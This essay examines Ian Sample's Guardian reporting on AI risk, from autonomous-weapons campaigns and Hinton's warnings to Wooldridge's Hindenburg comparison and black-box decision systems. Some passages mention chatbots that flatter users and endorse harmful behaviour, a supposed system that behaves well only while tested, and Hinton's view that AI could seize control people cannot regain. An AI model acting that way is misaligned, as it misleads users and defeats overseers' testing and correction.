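# Ian Sample's Guardian reporting on AI risk and the scientists who warn of it

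## Who Ian Sample is and which AI stories are his

Ian Sample is a British journalist who is science editor of the Guardian, a London-based daily newspaper, and a presenter of its podcast Science Weekly. Most of his work is not about artificial intelligence (AI), but for years he has also reported what scientists think of its dangers, including weapons that pick their own targets, programs whose decisions nobody can explain, and machines that might one day outthink the people who built them. These reports came out both before and after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Few Guardian readers will ever read a research paper on AI, so what they know about the scientists who raise the alarm, and those who think it overdone, comes largely from reporters like Sample.

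### From biomedical materials to the Guardian

Sample earned a PhD in biomedical materials at Queen Mary, University of London, according to his author page on the American news site Common Dreams. He then edited journals at the Institute of Physics, the professional body for physicists in Britain, and worked as a journalist at the magazine New Scientist before joining the Guardian in 2003.

The Association of British Science Writers' *Award Winners 1966-2023* lists at least six awards for Sample. Five were for stories on a drug that keeps combat troops awake for days (2004), a Kent tobacco farm that might supply a medicine (2006), the discovery of the Higgs boson (2013), a scientists' boycott of a Nasa conference (2014) and a hundred safety breaches at British laboratories that handle dangerous germs (2015). In 2023 the association named him British Science Journalist of the Year. None of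 the five stories is about AI, but the one on laboratory breaches shows that he was investigating risky research well before AI risk became a regular news topic.

The publisher Penguin writes in its biography of Sample that the association named him investigative journalist of the year in 2005. The association's own list includes no award to Sample for that year and no investigative category. It does include the 2004 prize for "best journalism on a science subject", which Sample shared with his colleague Rob Evans for the story about the drug. Penguin is probably referring to this award, but dating it by the ceremony rather than the article.

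Sample's book *Massive* (2010) follows the search for the Higgs boson, which physicists found in 2012 at Cern, the laboratory near Geneva. The physicist Michael Peskin (2011) reviewed it for Physics Today, and some of the criticisms bear on how Sample might handle any science story. Peskin thought that Sample "knows how to tell a story" and had been fair about how much credit Peter Higgs deserved. Peskin, who works at an electron accelerator laboratory, found the book less balanced on experimental physics and was annoyed that it hardly mentioned such laboratories. The most serious complaint was that Sample described discoveries as single dramatic events. For example, the book describes a detector flickering as it never had before. Peskin objected that the detectors had in fact recorded events that looked exactly like Higgs bosons, but the statistical evidence was weak.

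Reporters who cover AI face a similar temptation to focus on one famous scientist's change of heart. It makes a better story than the spread of opinion across the field, but readers learn less about the field from it.

The judges of the 2013 prize were happier with Sample's Higgs coverage. The Guardian reported in *Guardian's Ian Sample wins science journalism award* (2013) that they praised him for explaining difficult science in a critical but accessible way. That article calls him the paper's science correspondent, as does the association's 2014 entry. He was promoted to science editor sometime between that entry and 2 November 2023, when the notes to a Science Weekly episode, The Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023), gave him that title.

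### The science desk and the technology desk

A science editor covers a very wide range of subjects. When Channel 4 News appointed its first, it gave him the environment, climate change, energy, disease and public health as well as science. Sample's job is a little narrower because the Guardian has a separate environment editor. Even so, Edge's *Alok Jha*, a profile of a correspondent who joined the Guardian's science staff in the same year as Sample, describes a job that ranged from botany to space physics. National Observer's *Ian Sample* lists articles of his that the Canadian news site has republished, including one on microscopic plastics in diseased arteries and another on why moths fly towards lamps. A specialist editor on a British newspaper is usually a senior reporter who leads the coverage of a subject, and Sample still writes a lot of news.

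Reporters on the technology desk follow companies, products, the people who run them and the governments that try to regulate them. A science reporter is more likely to begin with a journal article, a conference or a call to a university. Both desks cover AI. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, is a business that publishes in scientific journals, so the same announcement can be both a technology story and a science story.

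Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, a guide for science reporters, argues that a science background helps in covering AI, because a reporter who knows a beat well can see past the hype and tell when a use of AI in research deserves notice. That seems right for a claim about proteins or fusion reactors, where the reporter can check results and call rival specialists. It is less clear how much a science background helps with a forecast that AI will kill everyone, because no laboratory can test it and the reporter has to weigh one expert's judgment against another's.

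### AI stories by other Guardian journalists

The byline is the line naming the reporter who wrote an article. It is the only safe test of what counts as Sample's work, because several of the Guardian's best-known stories on AI risk are by other people:

- In October 2016 Alex Hern reported the speech in which the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.
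- In August 2017 Samuel Gibbs covered an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Gibbs (2017), in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots*, quoted its warning of a "third revolution in warfare" after gunpowder and nuclear arms.
- In 2021 Nicola Davis interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described AI researchers as "spooked" by their own success.
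- In May 2023 Geneva Abdul covered the one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The story is Abdul (2023), *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*.
- Dan Milmo reported the warning of David Dalrymple, a researcher at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that the world may not have time to prepare for the risks of advanced AI.

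Any of these could easily be mistaken for Sample's work, because he has also reported on autonomous weapons and on Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement. Knowing the reporter's desk isn't always enough to tell them apart. Hern, Gibbs and Milmo covered technology, but Davis is a science correspondent and works on the same subjects as Sample. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, the Guardian Weekly, the paper's international magazine, ran an essay on the departure by the columnist John Naughton.

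Podcast episodes also need careful attribution, because the presenters of Science Weekly swap roles. In the November 2023 episode that gives Sample's title, Madeleine Finlay presented and Sample was the guest. In The Guardian's *Is AI making us stupid?* (2025), Sample asked the questions and Finlay helped to answer them. In The Guardian's *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023), a Christmas special, Finlay hosted and Davis interviewed the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Finlay also presented the March 2026 episode on AI in war. The Guardian's separate podcast series about AI, Black Box, is by Michael Safi, whom Sample interviewed before a live audience in September 2026.

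### The scientists he returns to, and their vocabulary

Five researchers appear repeatedly in Sample's coverage. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and two of them did much to create the technology they worry about.

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which Sample reviewed, Russell argues that a machine that pursues a fixed goal too single-mindedly could do enormous harm, and that designers should instead build machines that remain unsure what people want and so defer to them. Russell also campaigns against autonomous weapons.

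Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born scientist at the University of Toronto, spent decades working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the links. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. Hinton left Google after ten years there to speak freely about where the technology was heading, as Naughton (2023) recounted in *Careful what you wish for*. He later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics.

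Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He turned largely to AI safety after ChatGPT appeared, and has chaired the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence.

Michael Wooldridge has worked on AI for more than thirty years and gave the Royal Institution's televised Christmas lectures in 2023. He takes the harms of AI seriously but has generally been more skeptical than Russell, Hinton or Bengio that it will wipe people out, so he is a natural person for a reporter to ask for a second opinion.

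Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He is hard to classify because he builds AI, promotes its benefits, and also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

These people use several terms that sound alike. General-purpose AI matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Researchers also call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term once confined to technical papers whose meaning has since changed, according to Scientific American's *Artificial intelligence* page. Superintelligent AI is far more capable than people at almost every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future. A scientist can expect general-purpose AI within a few years and still think the existential risk is small, so a report that conflates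 the two misrepresents that scientist.

A lethal autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a killer robot, finds, selects and attacks people without a human approving each attack. It doesn't need to be especially clever. Gibbs gave the example of a sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North that can reportedly fire by itself, although people dispute whether the army uses it that way. Worries about such weapons are therefore much more immediate than worries about superintelligent machines, even when the same scientist voices both.

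A black box is a system whose route from input to decision nobody can inspect or explain. This matters in a courtroom or a hospital, where people may be owed a reason. It also matters in research. In *AI's black box problem*, an essay for the magazine Physics World, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI gives physicists answers they can't understand.

### What a set of articles can show about a reporter

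Framing means the choices that shape how a story reads: what comes first, whom the reporter quotes, and which doubts appear and where. Anyone with the text can check these things. For example, the first six paragraphs of Gibbs's story on the weapons letter present the signatories' case and no objection to it. The possibility that AI's wider destructive potential may be distant comes up in the twelfth paragraph, and the British government's opposition to a ban comes up in the fifteenth.

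Readers will still not know whether Gibbs agreed with the letter. News reports open with the new event by convention, and the new event was the letter. A reporter who thought the campaign foolish might have written the same six paragraphs. Likewise, when Sample quotes Hinton or Russell on the end of civilisation, the opinion is theirs, and his article shows only that he judged it worth reporting. A signed book review is better evidence of what he thinks, because readers expect a review to give the writer's own verdict.

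Headlines are weaker evidence still, because at most newspapers editors write them, not reporters. The headline on Gibbs's story names Elon Musk first and calls the signatories "experts". In the article, Gibbs also identifies them as founders of AI and robotics companies, which is a different sort of authority. The page doesn't show who wrote the headline.

Guardian articles sometimes change after publication. When the paper reported Sample's prize in 2013, the first version left out that he had shared it with Geoff Brumfiel of Nature, and the paper added a sentence saying so about eleven hours later. Someone who read only the early version would have thought Sample won alone. If an argument about Sample's framing depends on a missing doubt or a missing name, it matters which version of the article the critic read.

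The choice of which stories to cover is the hardest to interpret. A reporter's stories over ten years form a pattern, but it also depends on what editors assign, whether colleagues get to a story first, and who is on holiday. Sample's byline is missing from the Guardian's main report of the extinction statement, one of the biggest AI risk stories of 2023. That could reflect his view of the statement, or Abdul may just have been on shift.

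## News reports of scientists' warnings, before and after ChatGPT

In November 2017 Sample reported on scientists who wanted the United Nations (UN) to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and in July 2018 on AI researchers who pledged never to help build them. After ChatGPT came out, he covered Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize in October 2024 and, in February 2026, Michael Wooldridge's fear that AI could fall out of use as airships did. The four news reports are comparable, but their occasions differed. Campaigners give a reporter a list of people who already agree, while a prize or a lecture focuses attention on one or two people.

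### The 2017 call for a ban

The 2017 report begins with the plot of a short film, so readers picture a drone attack before they hear anyone argue that it could happen. In the film, a company unveils a tiny drone that hunts and kills people, the drones fall into the wrong hands, and politicians and activists die. Sample then explains that Stuart Russell and other campaigners were about to show the film at a UN meeting on conventional weapons.

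Russell argued that it very nearly could. Engineers already had all the parts, he said, and combining them would be easier than building a self-driving car, because a car has to perform to a much higher standard. A weapon can miss one target in ten and still be useful, while a car that misreads even one junction in a thousand is useless. That makes sense, but it is less clear that a drone that works in a demonstration would also work against an army that jams signals and shoots back. Sample quotes nobody on that point.

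Later events have mostly supported Russell's position. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of striking without an operator had attacked fighters in Libya the year before, although it did not establish that the drones were acting alone at the time.

Sample also quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield University who had been warning about such weapons for ten years. Sharkey feared an arms race in submarines, jets and tanks that find their own targets. Like Russell, he was not a neutral source, because he chaired a campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

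The only opposing view is the Foreign Office's from 2015, when British officials said they saw no need for a ban because international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already covered these weapons. Gibbs had also relied on the British government for opposition when he reported the open letter three months earlier. The ministry is a weak choice of opponent because its point about existing law doesn't address Russell's claim that the weapons would be cheap, easy to make and able to kill on a huge scale.

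### The 2018 pledge

Eight months later Sample opened more conventionally, reporting that thousands of AI scientists had declared that they would not help to develop or make robots that can attack people without human oversight. He named Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among more than 2,400 signatories. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the pledge and had also released the film. Conn (2018) counted individual signatories from 90 countries, and more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, in the institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

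Sample went beyond the announcement by quoting Yoshua Bengio and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, neither of whom is quoted in the announcement. But all three experts in his story had signed the pledge. The third, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, also helped to organise it.

Bengio hoped the pledge would shame companies out of building autonomous weapons. He pointed out that American companies stopped making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty against them, because the treaty and public disgust had made the business disreputable.

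Walsh and Suchman were more modest. Walsh conceded that nobody can stop a determined person from building such a weapon, just as nobody can stop them from building a chemical one, but he thought governments could keep arms companies from selling such weapons openly. Suchman accepted that researchers cannot control what others do with their published work, but said they can still follow where it goes, object in public and refuse to help.

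The doubts in the 2018 report come from people who support the pledge, and they concern how much it can achieve. Sample also mentions the British government's assurance that it was not developing such weapons, but he doesn't explain why a sensible person might oppose a ban.

### Would a ban hold?

Campaigners' moral argument for a ban is that a machine should never decide who lives and who dies, however accurate it becomes. Walsh says in the institute's announcement that machines "do not have the ethics to do so". Their practical argument is that the weapons would make everyone less safe, including the countries that built them first. Conn explains that campaigners expect the weapons to be easy to hack and likely to reach the black market, where people outside any government's control could get them. Campaigners also cite the existing bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedent.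 By April 2018, twenty-six countries supported some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development.

The best objection comes from Tom Simpson, a former Royal Marines commando who teaches philosophy and public policy at Oxford. He was answering a 2015 open letter that predicted autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Simpson agreed that the world would be better without these weapons, but denied that this gives Western countries a reason to stop developing them. The world would be better without war too, but a country does nothing wrong by preparing for war while its rivals do the same.

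Simpson judged a ban by whether it would bind enemies as well as friends. He thought it might for large, expensive systems, because only a few countries can make them and the factories and tests are visible. He thought it "deeply implausible" for weapons that someone could build in a basement. He added that an army can defend itself against a swarm of small drones only with a swarm of its own, and that whether the software looks for machines or people is a detail. If he is right, banning only offensive weapons would not work, because a small change would make defensive weapons offensive.

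This last point directly challenges the pledge. The institute's definition leaves out systems that only defend against other weapons, on the grounds that "lethal" implies killing a person. But if Simpson is right that changing the target is easy, an inspector could not tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one by looking at it.

Bengio's landmine example is the obvious reply to Simpson's argument, because landmines are about as cheap and simple as weapons get, and the treaty against them still cut their use and trade. But as Simpson's argument would predict, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Shame also has limited influence on companies. DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge, but in February 2025 Google dropped its own, broader promise not to build AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Google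 didn't renounce the pledge, but the change suggests that the stigma Bengio hoped for has not taken hold.

But Simpson's account of the Kalashnikov supports Walsh. Simpson says the rifle became the weapon of small wars largely because the Soviet Union gave it to insurgents it favoured, and that stocks spread further after the Soviet collapse. If supply by states mattered that much, limiting supply could save many lives even though some people would evade the limits. Simpson also wanted serious arms control, so he and Walsh are closer than they first appear.

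The moral argument is harder to settle. Simpson allows an exception for weapons that are wrong in themselves, such as dum-dum bullets, which cause needless suffering, but assumes autonomous weapons are not among them. Walsh thinks they are, and someone who agrees can support a ban even if half the world ignores it.

In 2023 the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked government experts to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary general, António Guterres, also called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty there.

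### Hawking, and the summits

Stephen Hawking died in March 2018, between the two weapons reports. One of his best-known opinions was that AI could end the human race. Sample gave AI one sentence in his long report, *Stephen Hawking, modern cosmology's brightest star, dies aged 76*, writing that Hawking had joined Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in warning of a military AI arms race and calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. A Vietnamese news site published a shorter version, CAND's *Stephen Hawking, modern cosmology's brightest star, dies aged 76*, with a credit to the Guardian. In that version, the sentence is about the "worst applications" of AI, again with autonomous weapons as the example.

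Neither version mentions extinction by AI. The longer one reports Hawking's belief that humans would not last another thousand years unless they spread into space, so Sample was willing to include a gloomy forecast. An account of Hawking's whole life has to leave most things out, and it would be wrong to read much into one sentence, but it fits the two weapons reports. The AI danger in Sample's 2017 and 2018 news stories was a drone with a warhead, and they hardly mentioned superintelligent AI.

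Sample appears to have no byline on the Guardian's main reports on British AI governance or on the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

### Hinton's Nobel prize

By October 2024, Hinton's warnings were famous enough for Sample to mention them in the first sentence of his report on the physics Nobel. He described the winners as two researchers who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, one of whom later warned of the harm it might do.

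The other laureate was John Hopfield of Princeton University. In 1982 he described a neural network that works as a memory. Training adjusts its links so that the patterns it stores have low "energy", a quantity borrowed from the physics of magnets. Given a blurred or incomplete picture, the network changes its units step by step to lower the energy, until it settles on the stored pattern that fits best.

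Hinton and his colleagues built on this between 1982 and 1985 with the Boltzmann machine. They added hidden units, which do not represent any part of the input and so let the network learn more complicated relationships. A Boltzmann machine learns how probable different patterns are, rather than recalling particular patterns as Hopfield's network does, so it can sort examples into classes. It was slow to train, but in 2002 Hinton helped develop a much faster method for a modified version. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Christian Igel, who credits Hinton with reviving the field under the name deep learning.

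The doubter in Sample's report is Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University. She accepted that neural networks had changed physics research but questioned whether they were a product of it. That is a fair question about the prize, and part of the answer is that Hopfield's network is described by the same mathematics as certain magnetic materials. But her question has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. A hurried reader could see a warning followed by a skeptical professor and think they had read both sides of an argument about risk, when they had read only Hinton's.

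Hinton fears that people could lose control of AI. Physics Today reported that at the press conference for the prize, he pointed out that people have never had to live with "things smarter than us". He has argued in many interviews that gaining more control over its surroundings would help an AI system with almost any goal, because control helps with nearly everything, and that people might then be unable to take it back. Critics reply that a system can be very capable without wanting anything. Sample's report on the prize didn't have to settle this disagreement, but he put the warning in the first sentence and left out the critics' reply.

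Physics Today covered the same award but left the warning until its second-to-last paragraph. Readership probably explains most of the difference. Physicists wanted to know why computer scientists had won their prize, while Guardian readers were likely to remember Hinton for leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Even so, Sample chose to define him by the warning as well as the work.

### Wooldridge and the Hindenburg

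The February 2026 report opens with a very different fear, that the race to sell AI would end in a disaster that destroys public confidence in it. Sample interviewed Wooldridge for the report shortly before Wooldridge lectured at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

Wooldridge's comparison is with the Hindenburg, a German airship more than 800 feet long that carried passengers across the Atlantic. In 1937 a spark ignited its hydrogen as it came in to land in New Jersey. People around the world saw footage of the fire, and the airship business never recovered. Landymore, who covered the interview for the technology site Futurism in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes Wooldridge as saying that a similar moment "is a real risk for AI".

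Wooldridge blamed commercial pressure, which he called "unbearable". Companies are competing for customers with a promising technology that is "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be". A company that waits to find the faults may lose the market to a rival. His examples of what might go wrong included a software update that makes self-driving cars kill people and a bad decision by an AI system that brings down a large company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), a summary of a later interview on New Zealand's public radio, adds an AI-driven attack on airline computers.

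Michael Wooldridge's technical reason for worry is that today's systems fail in ways nobody can predict. Hertford, his Oxford college, reports in *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) that he contrasted chatbots, which work mainly by matching patterns in vast amounts of data, with older programs that compute a reliable answer to a well-defined problem. A chatbot may do something most people can't and then contradict itself, or fail to revise its conclusions sensibly when given new information. The Royal Society's abstract for the event, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), says such systems appear to be "confident, articulate experts". Their failures are more dangerous because the wrong answers sound just like the right ones.

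Wooldridge also objected to chatbots that act like friends. He told Sample that they are "just glorified spreadsheets", and preferred the computer in *Star Trek*, which admits when it has "insufficient data". A study in the journal Science, reported by Stanford University (2026), is good evidence for this part of his case. It found that chatbots giving personal advice were far more agreeable than people and endorsed even harmful or illegal behaviour. Users of the flattering chatbots became surer that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred these chatbots. Companies competing for users therefore have a reason to keep the flattery, which is the commercial pressure Wooldridge described.

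Hinton fears that machines will become too capable for people to control, while Wooldridge fears nearly the opposite, that people will trust machines too much and companies will release them too early. The disasters Wooldridge describes would not require superintelligent AI or a machine with aims of its own. Better testing and slower releases would help a lot in preventing a faulty car update, but would help less with a system that detected it was being tested and behaved well until the test was over.

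The phrase "glorified spreadsheets" is the weakest part of Wooldridge's case. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman sells these models, but his description would not fit a spreadsheet. Wooldridge could rightly reply that a tool may outperform people and still be a tool, but the phrase gives readers little idea of how much damage such a tool could do.

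The analogy is also flawed because airship passengers had an alternative. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes, which began scheduled passenger flights across the Atlantic two years after the fire. A terrible accident with AI would certainly bring lawsuits and new laws, and might end one product or company, but there is no replacement ready for the technology as a whole.

Wooldridge's warning also became more confident in other outlets' coverage. In his interview with Sample, he spoke of a real risk. Futurism wrote in its headline that AI was "heading for" the disaster, and RNZ reported that he predicted one of these failures would happen, though he may have gone further on the radio. People who saw only the second-hand reports probably didn't learn that he told his Royal Society audience the lecture was not a critique of AI.

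### How other reporters handled doubt

Other outlets' coverage was also changing over these years. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets in 2018. They found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and that industry sources outnumbered academics by almost two to one. Sample's pledge story came out in those months. Its three experts were one-sided on the question of a ban, but all were academics rather than the more common industry sources.

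After ChatGPT, the risk of extinction itself became news. In May 2023 the Nigerian broadcaster TVC News, in a story that includes an interview given to the BBC, said that coverage of the "existential" threat had "snowballed" since an open letter that March called for a halt to work on more powerful AI. This is one journalist's impression, not a count, but it is plausible. Sample's news reports only partly follow the trend. They mention Hinton's fear prominently in 2024, but the only one of the four reports devoted entirely to a warning made after ChatGPT is about rushed products.

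Some reporters put doubts about extinction near the top of their stories. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* covers the statement Abdul reported for the Guardian, and its fourth paragraph reads, "But others say the fears are overblown." In the September 2026 story, Axios put a "reality check" before its explanation of the odds experts give, telling readers there is no scientific way to calculate them.

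Sample's reports on the weapons campaign have no such line. Perhaps they needed one less, since an engineer can assess whether a drone is easier to build than a car, but nobody can assess the odds of extinction in the same way. But Sample could then have asked an engineer. He could also have cited Simpson's argument, which had been public for two years when he wrote the first report.

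## Reports on unexplained decisions and on DeepMind's discoveries

In the same month as his report on the killer-drone film, Sample published a long feature about programs already used to judge people. In *Computer Says No*, Sample (2017) described making AI fair, accountable and transparent as one of the most crucial areas of AI research. The harm in this feature is that someone loses a job, a loan or years of freedom and can't find out why. Eighteen days earlier, he had reported on a new Go-playing program from DeepMind, and that report hardly mentioned harm.

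In both stories people have to trust a system whose workings they can't follow. Sample had good reason to worry about this more in the feature. A biologist who doubts a predicted protein shape can check it in the laboratory, but nobody can fully check a prediction that a man will reoffend, because prison changes what he does next. The stories also differ in tone for a less respectable reason, since DeepMind supplied one of them.

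### The Houston teachers and Eric Loomis

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a program that compared their pupils' test scores with statewide averages. The ratings could earn a teacher a bonus or lead to dismissal. Some teachers thought their ratings were wrong but had no way to check, because the SAS Institute, the company behind the program, treated its formula as a trade secret. They sued, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that the ratings might violate their right to a fair procedure. The judge also noted that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The district settled that October, paying the teachers' legal fees and agreeing not to dismiss anyone over a score that the teacher couldn't verify.

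Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge cited a rating from the program Compas, which put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed because he couldn't examine how Compas had reached its rating. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, finding that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. However, it required future reports to include a warning to judges about the limits of such scores.

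The two cases make a good comparison, because much the same complaint succeeded in one court and failed in another. But they are an odd introduction to the dangers of AI. Both programs were statistical formulas, not neural networks, and a company could have published them but chose to keep them secret. A court can order a company to hand over a formula like that. The makers of a neural network can publish every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, so a court order wouldn't produce an explanation.

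### Two ways to get an explanation

Klaus-Robert Müller, a professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Berlin, and his colleagues developed one remedy, Layerwise Relevance Propagation, which traces a decision back to the inputs behind it. If a neural network gives a photograph a score for "horse", the method divides that score among the units in the previous layer in proportion to how much each one contributed. If one unit supplied three-quarters of the signal and another supplied a quarter, a score of 8 is split into 6 and 2. The method then divides those numbers among the units in the layer before that, and so on, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the pixels of the photograph. The decision depended most on the pixels with the largest shares.

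Müller's team tried this on two systems that were both good at finding horses in a standard collection of pictures. The neural network relied on the animal, while an older and simpler kind of program relied on a copyright tag that appeared in the corner of many of the horse pictures. In 2019 the team reported that when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the older program classified the car as a horse. Accuracy tests hadn't exposed the problem because the test pictures had the same tags.

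The method needs access to the numbers inside the system, which SAS refused to give. It also shows only which inputs mattered, so if it picked out a borrower's postcode, someone would still have to know that a postcode can stand in for race.

Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at Oxford who studies the regulation of AI, proposed finding the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, which doesn't require examining the system's inner workings. In the feature's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. To find that figure, a computer tries altered versions of the real application and looks for the one closest to the original that the bank's system would approve. Wachter and her colleagues suggested scaling each item by how much it usually varies between people, so that the computer can compare a change in income with a change in age.

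The applicant learns something useful and the bank keeps its formula secret. But often more than one small change would work. A smaller loan might have worked as well as a higher salary, and the bank can choose which to mention. The answer also doesn't show whether £45,000 is a fair threshold. This kind of answer would have done little for the Houston teachers, who suspected that their scores were wrong. A teacher who hears that her pupils needed three more marks still doesn't know whether the district mixed up her pupils with someone else's.

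Sample had covered another proposal that July that used the term "black box" in nearly the opposite sense. Winfield (2017) argued in *The case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store data from its sensors and its internal state. Investigators could then reconstruct an accident. If the robot ran on a neural network, they would know what it detected just beforehand, but they might still need something like Müller's method to work out why it reacted as it did.

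### Where the legal safeguard stops

When the feature came out, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was six months from taking effect. It gives people some protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone, by letting them ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Sample explained that this safeguard disappears once a human takes part in the decision. A bank could have a clerk approve the computer's refusals and argue that the clerk decided. Regulators say that approval without real review doesn't count, but a customer can hardly tell how much thought the clerk gave the case. A similar rule in Wisconsin would not have helped Loomis, because a human judge sentenced him.

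Sample also reported a call for a European watchdog to police such systems. Inspectors could examine a secret formula without publishing it, so a watchdog would have suited the Houston case better than either technical method. It would be less useful for a system that its makers don't understand.

As of 2026, the GDPR safeguard still covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI.

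The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, went further and urged public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to ban black box systems. Hinton argued against such bans in 2020. He asked whether people would want to outlaw an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, when a human surgeon cures 80%. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had argued the year before that people rarely face this choice, because on the kind of records that courts and banks keep, a simple formula that anyone can read usually predicts about as well as a black box. She is probably right about Compas, because in 2018 two researchers at Dartmouth College matched its accuracy using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions. Hinton's argument is stronger for medical scans, where simple formulas can't match the accuracy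 of black box systems.

As in the weapons reports, the experts in the feature are all on the same side. They are researchers, including Müller and Wachter, and no company that develops AI answers them. SAS could have said that secrecy keeps rivals from copying its work, or that a head teacher's opinion of a colleague isn't very transparent either. The second is a good point that readers would have benefited from hearing.

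### From Go to proteins

AlphaGo made DeepMind famous. Go is a board game with too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games between strong human players. According to Google DeepMind, it then beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. In *'It's able to create knowledge itself'*, Sample (2017) explained that it played itself millions of times, placing stones at random at first. During a game, a search procedure looks ahead while a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Google DeepMind (2017) describes how the network then trains on these games and gets better at predicting both the moves and the winner. A better network improves the search, which produces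 better games to train on. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

Sample mentions risk in only one clause of this report, in the tenth of its sixteen paragraphs, where a general explanation of AI says that the technology "raises serious issues of ethics, governance, privacy and law". He doesn't attribute this to an expert, and the paragraph would fit almost any story about AI. Three paragraphs later, the only skeptic, Eleni Vasilaki of Sheffield University, questions what AI can do, pointing out that robots were still bad at walking, running and kicking a ball. That was a fair comment in 2017, but humanoid robots have since run half marathons.

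Sample writes in his third paragraph that the program's talents "can now be turned to a host of real-world problems". In his last, he writes that it can work only on problems that a computer can simulate perfectly, which rules out driving a car. The Guardian repeated this limit halfway down in a line set apart from the text, where hurried readers might see it. The two claims are still hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one is more accurate.

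Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer worried about superintelligent AI, had long argued that AI might go from weak to overwhelming very quickly. He treated the same result as evidence for his view, since a program simpler than its predecessors had overtaken centuries of human play in three days. The obvious reply is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while most of life has neither. Sample's last paragraph provided material for this reply. He also quoted Demis Hassabis as saying that AI able to match people across a huge range of tasks was still a long way off, but he didn't include the views of anyone worried about what would happen when it arrived.

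The report also said that AlphaGo Zero was working out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, had told Sample that training AlphaGo Zero without human data "removed the constraints of human knowledge". But AlphaFold, the system that made DeepMind's name in biology, depended on decades of laboratory work. It trained on thousands of proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out.

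Sample reported on the first version of AlphaFold in December 2018. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Predicts 3D Shapes of Proteins* reproduces long passages of the Guardian report, which explain the method clearly. A neural network predicts the distances between pairs of amino acids and the angles of the bonds that join them. The program then adjusts this draft structure to find the arrangement that needs the least energy. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Among the 98 entrants, AlphaFold made the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, while the runner-up did so for three.

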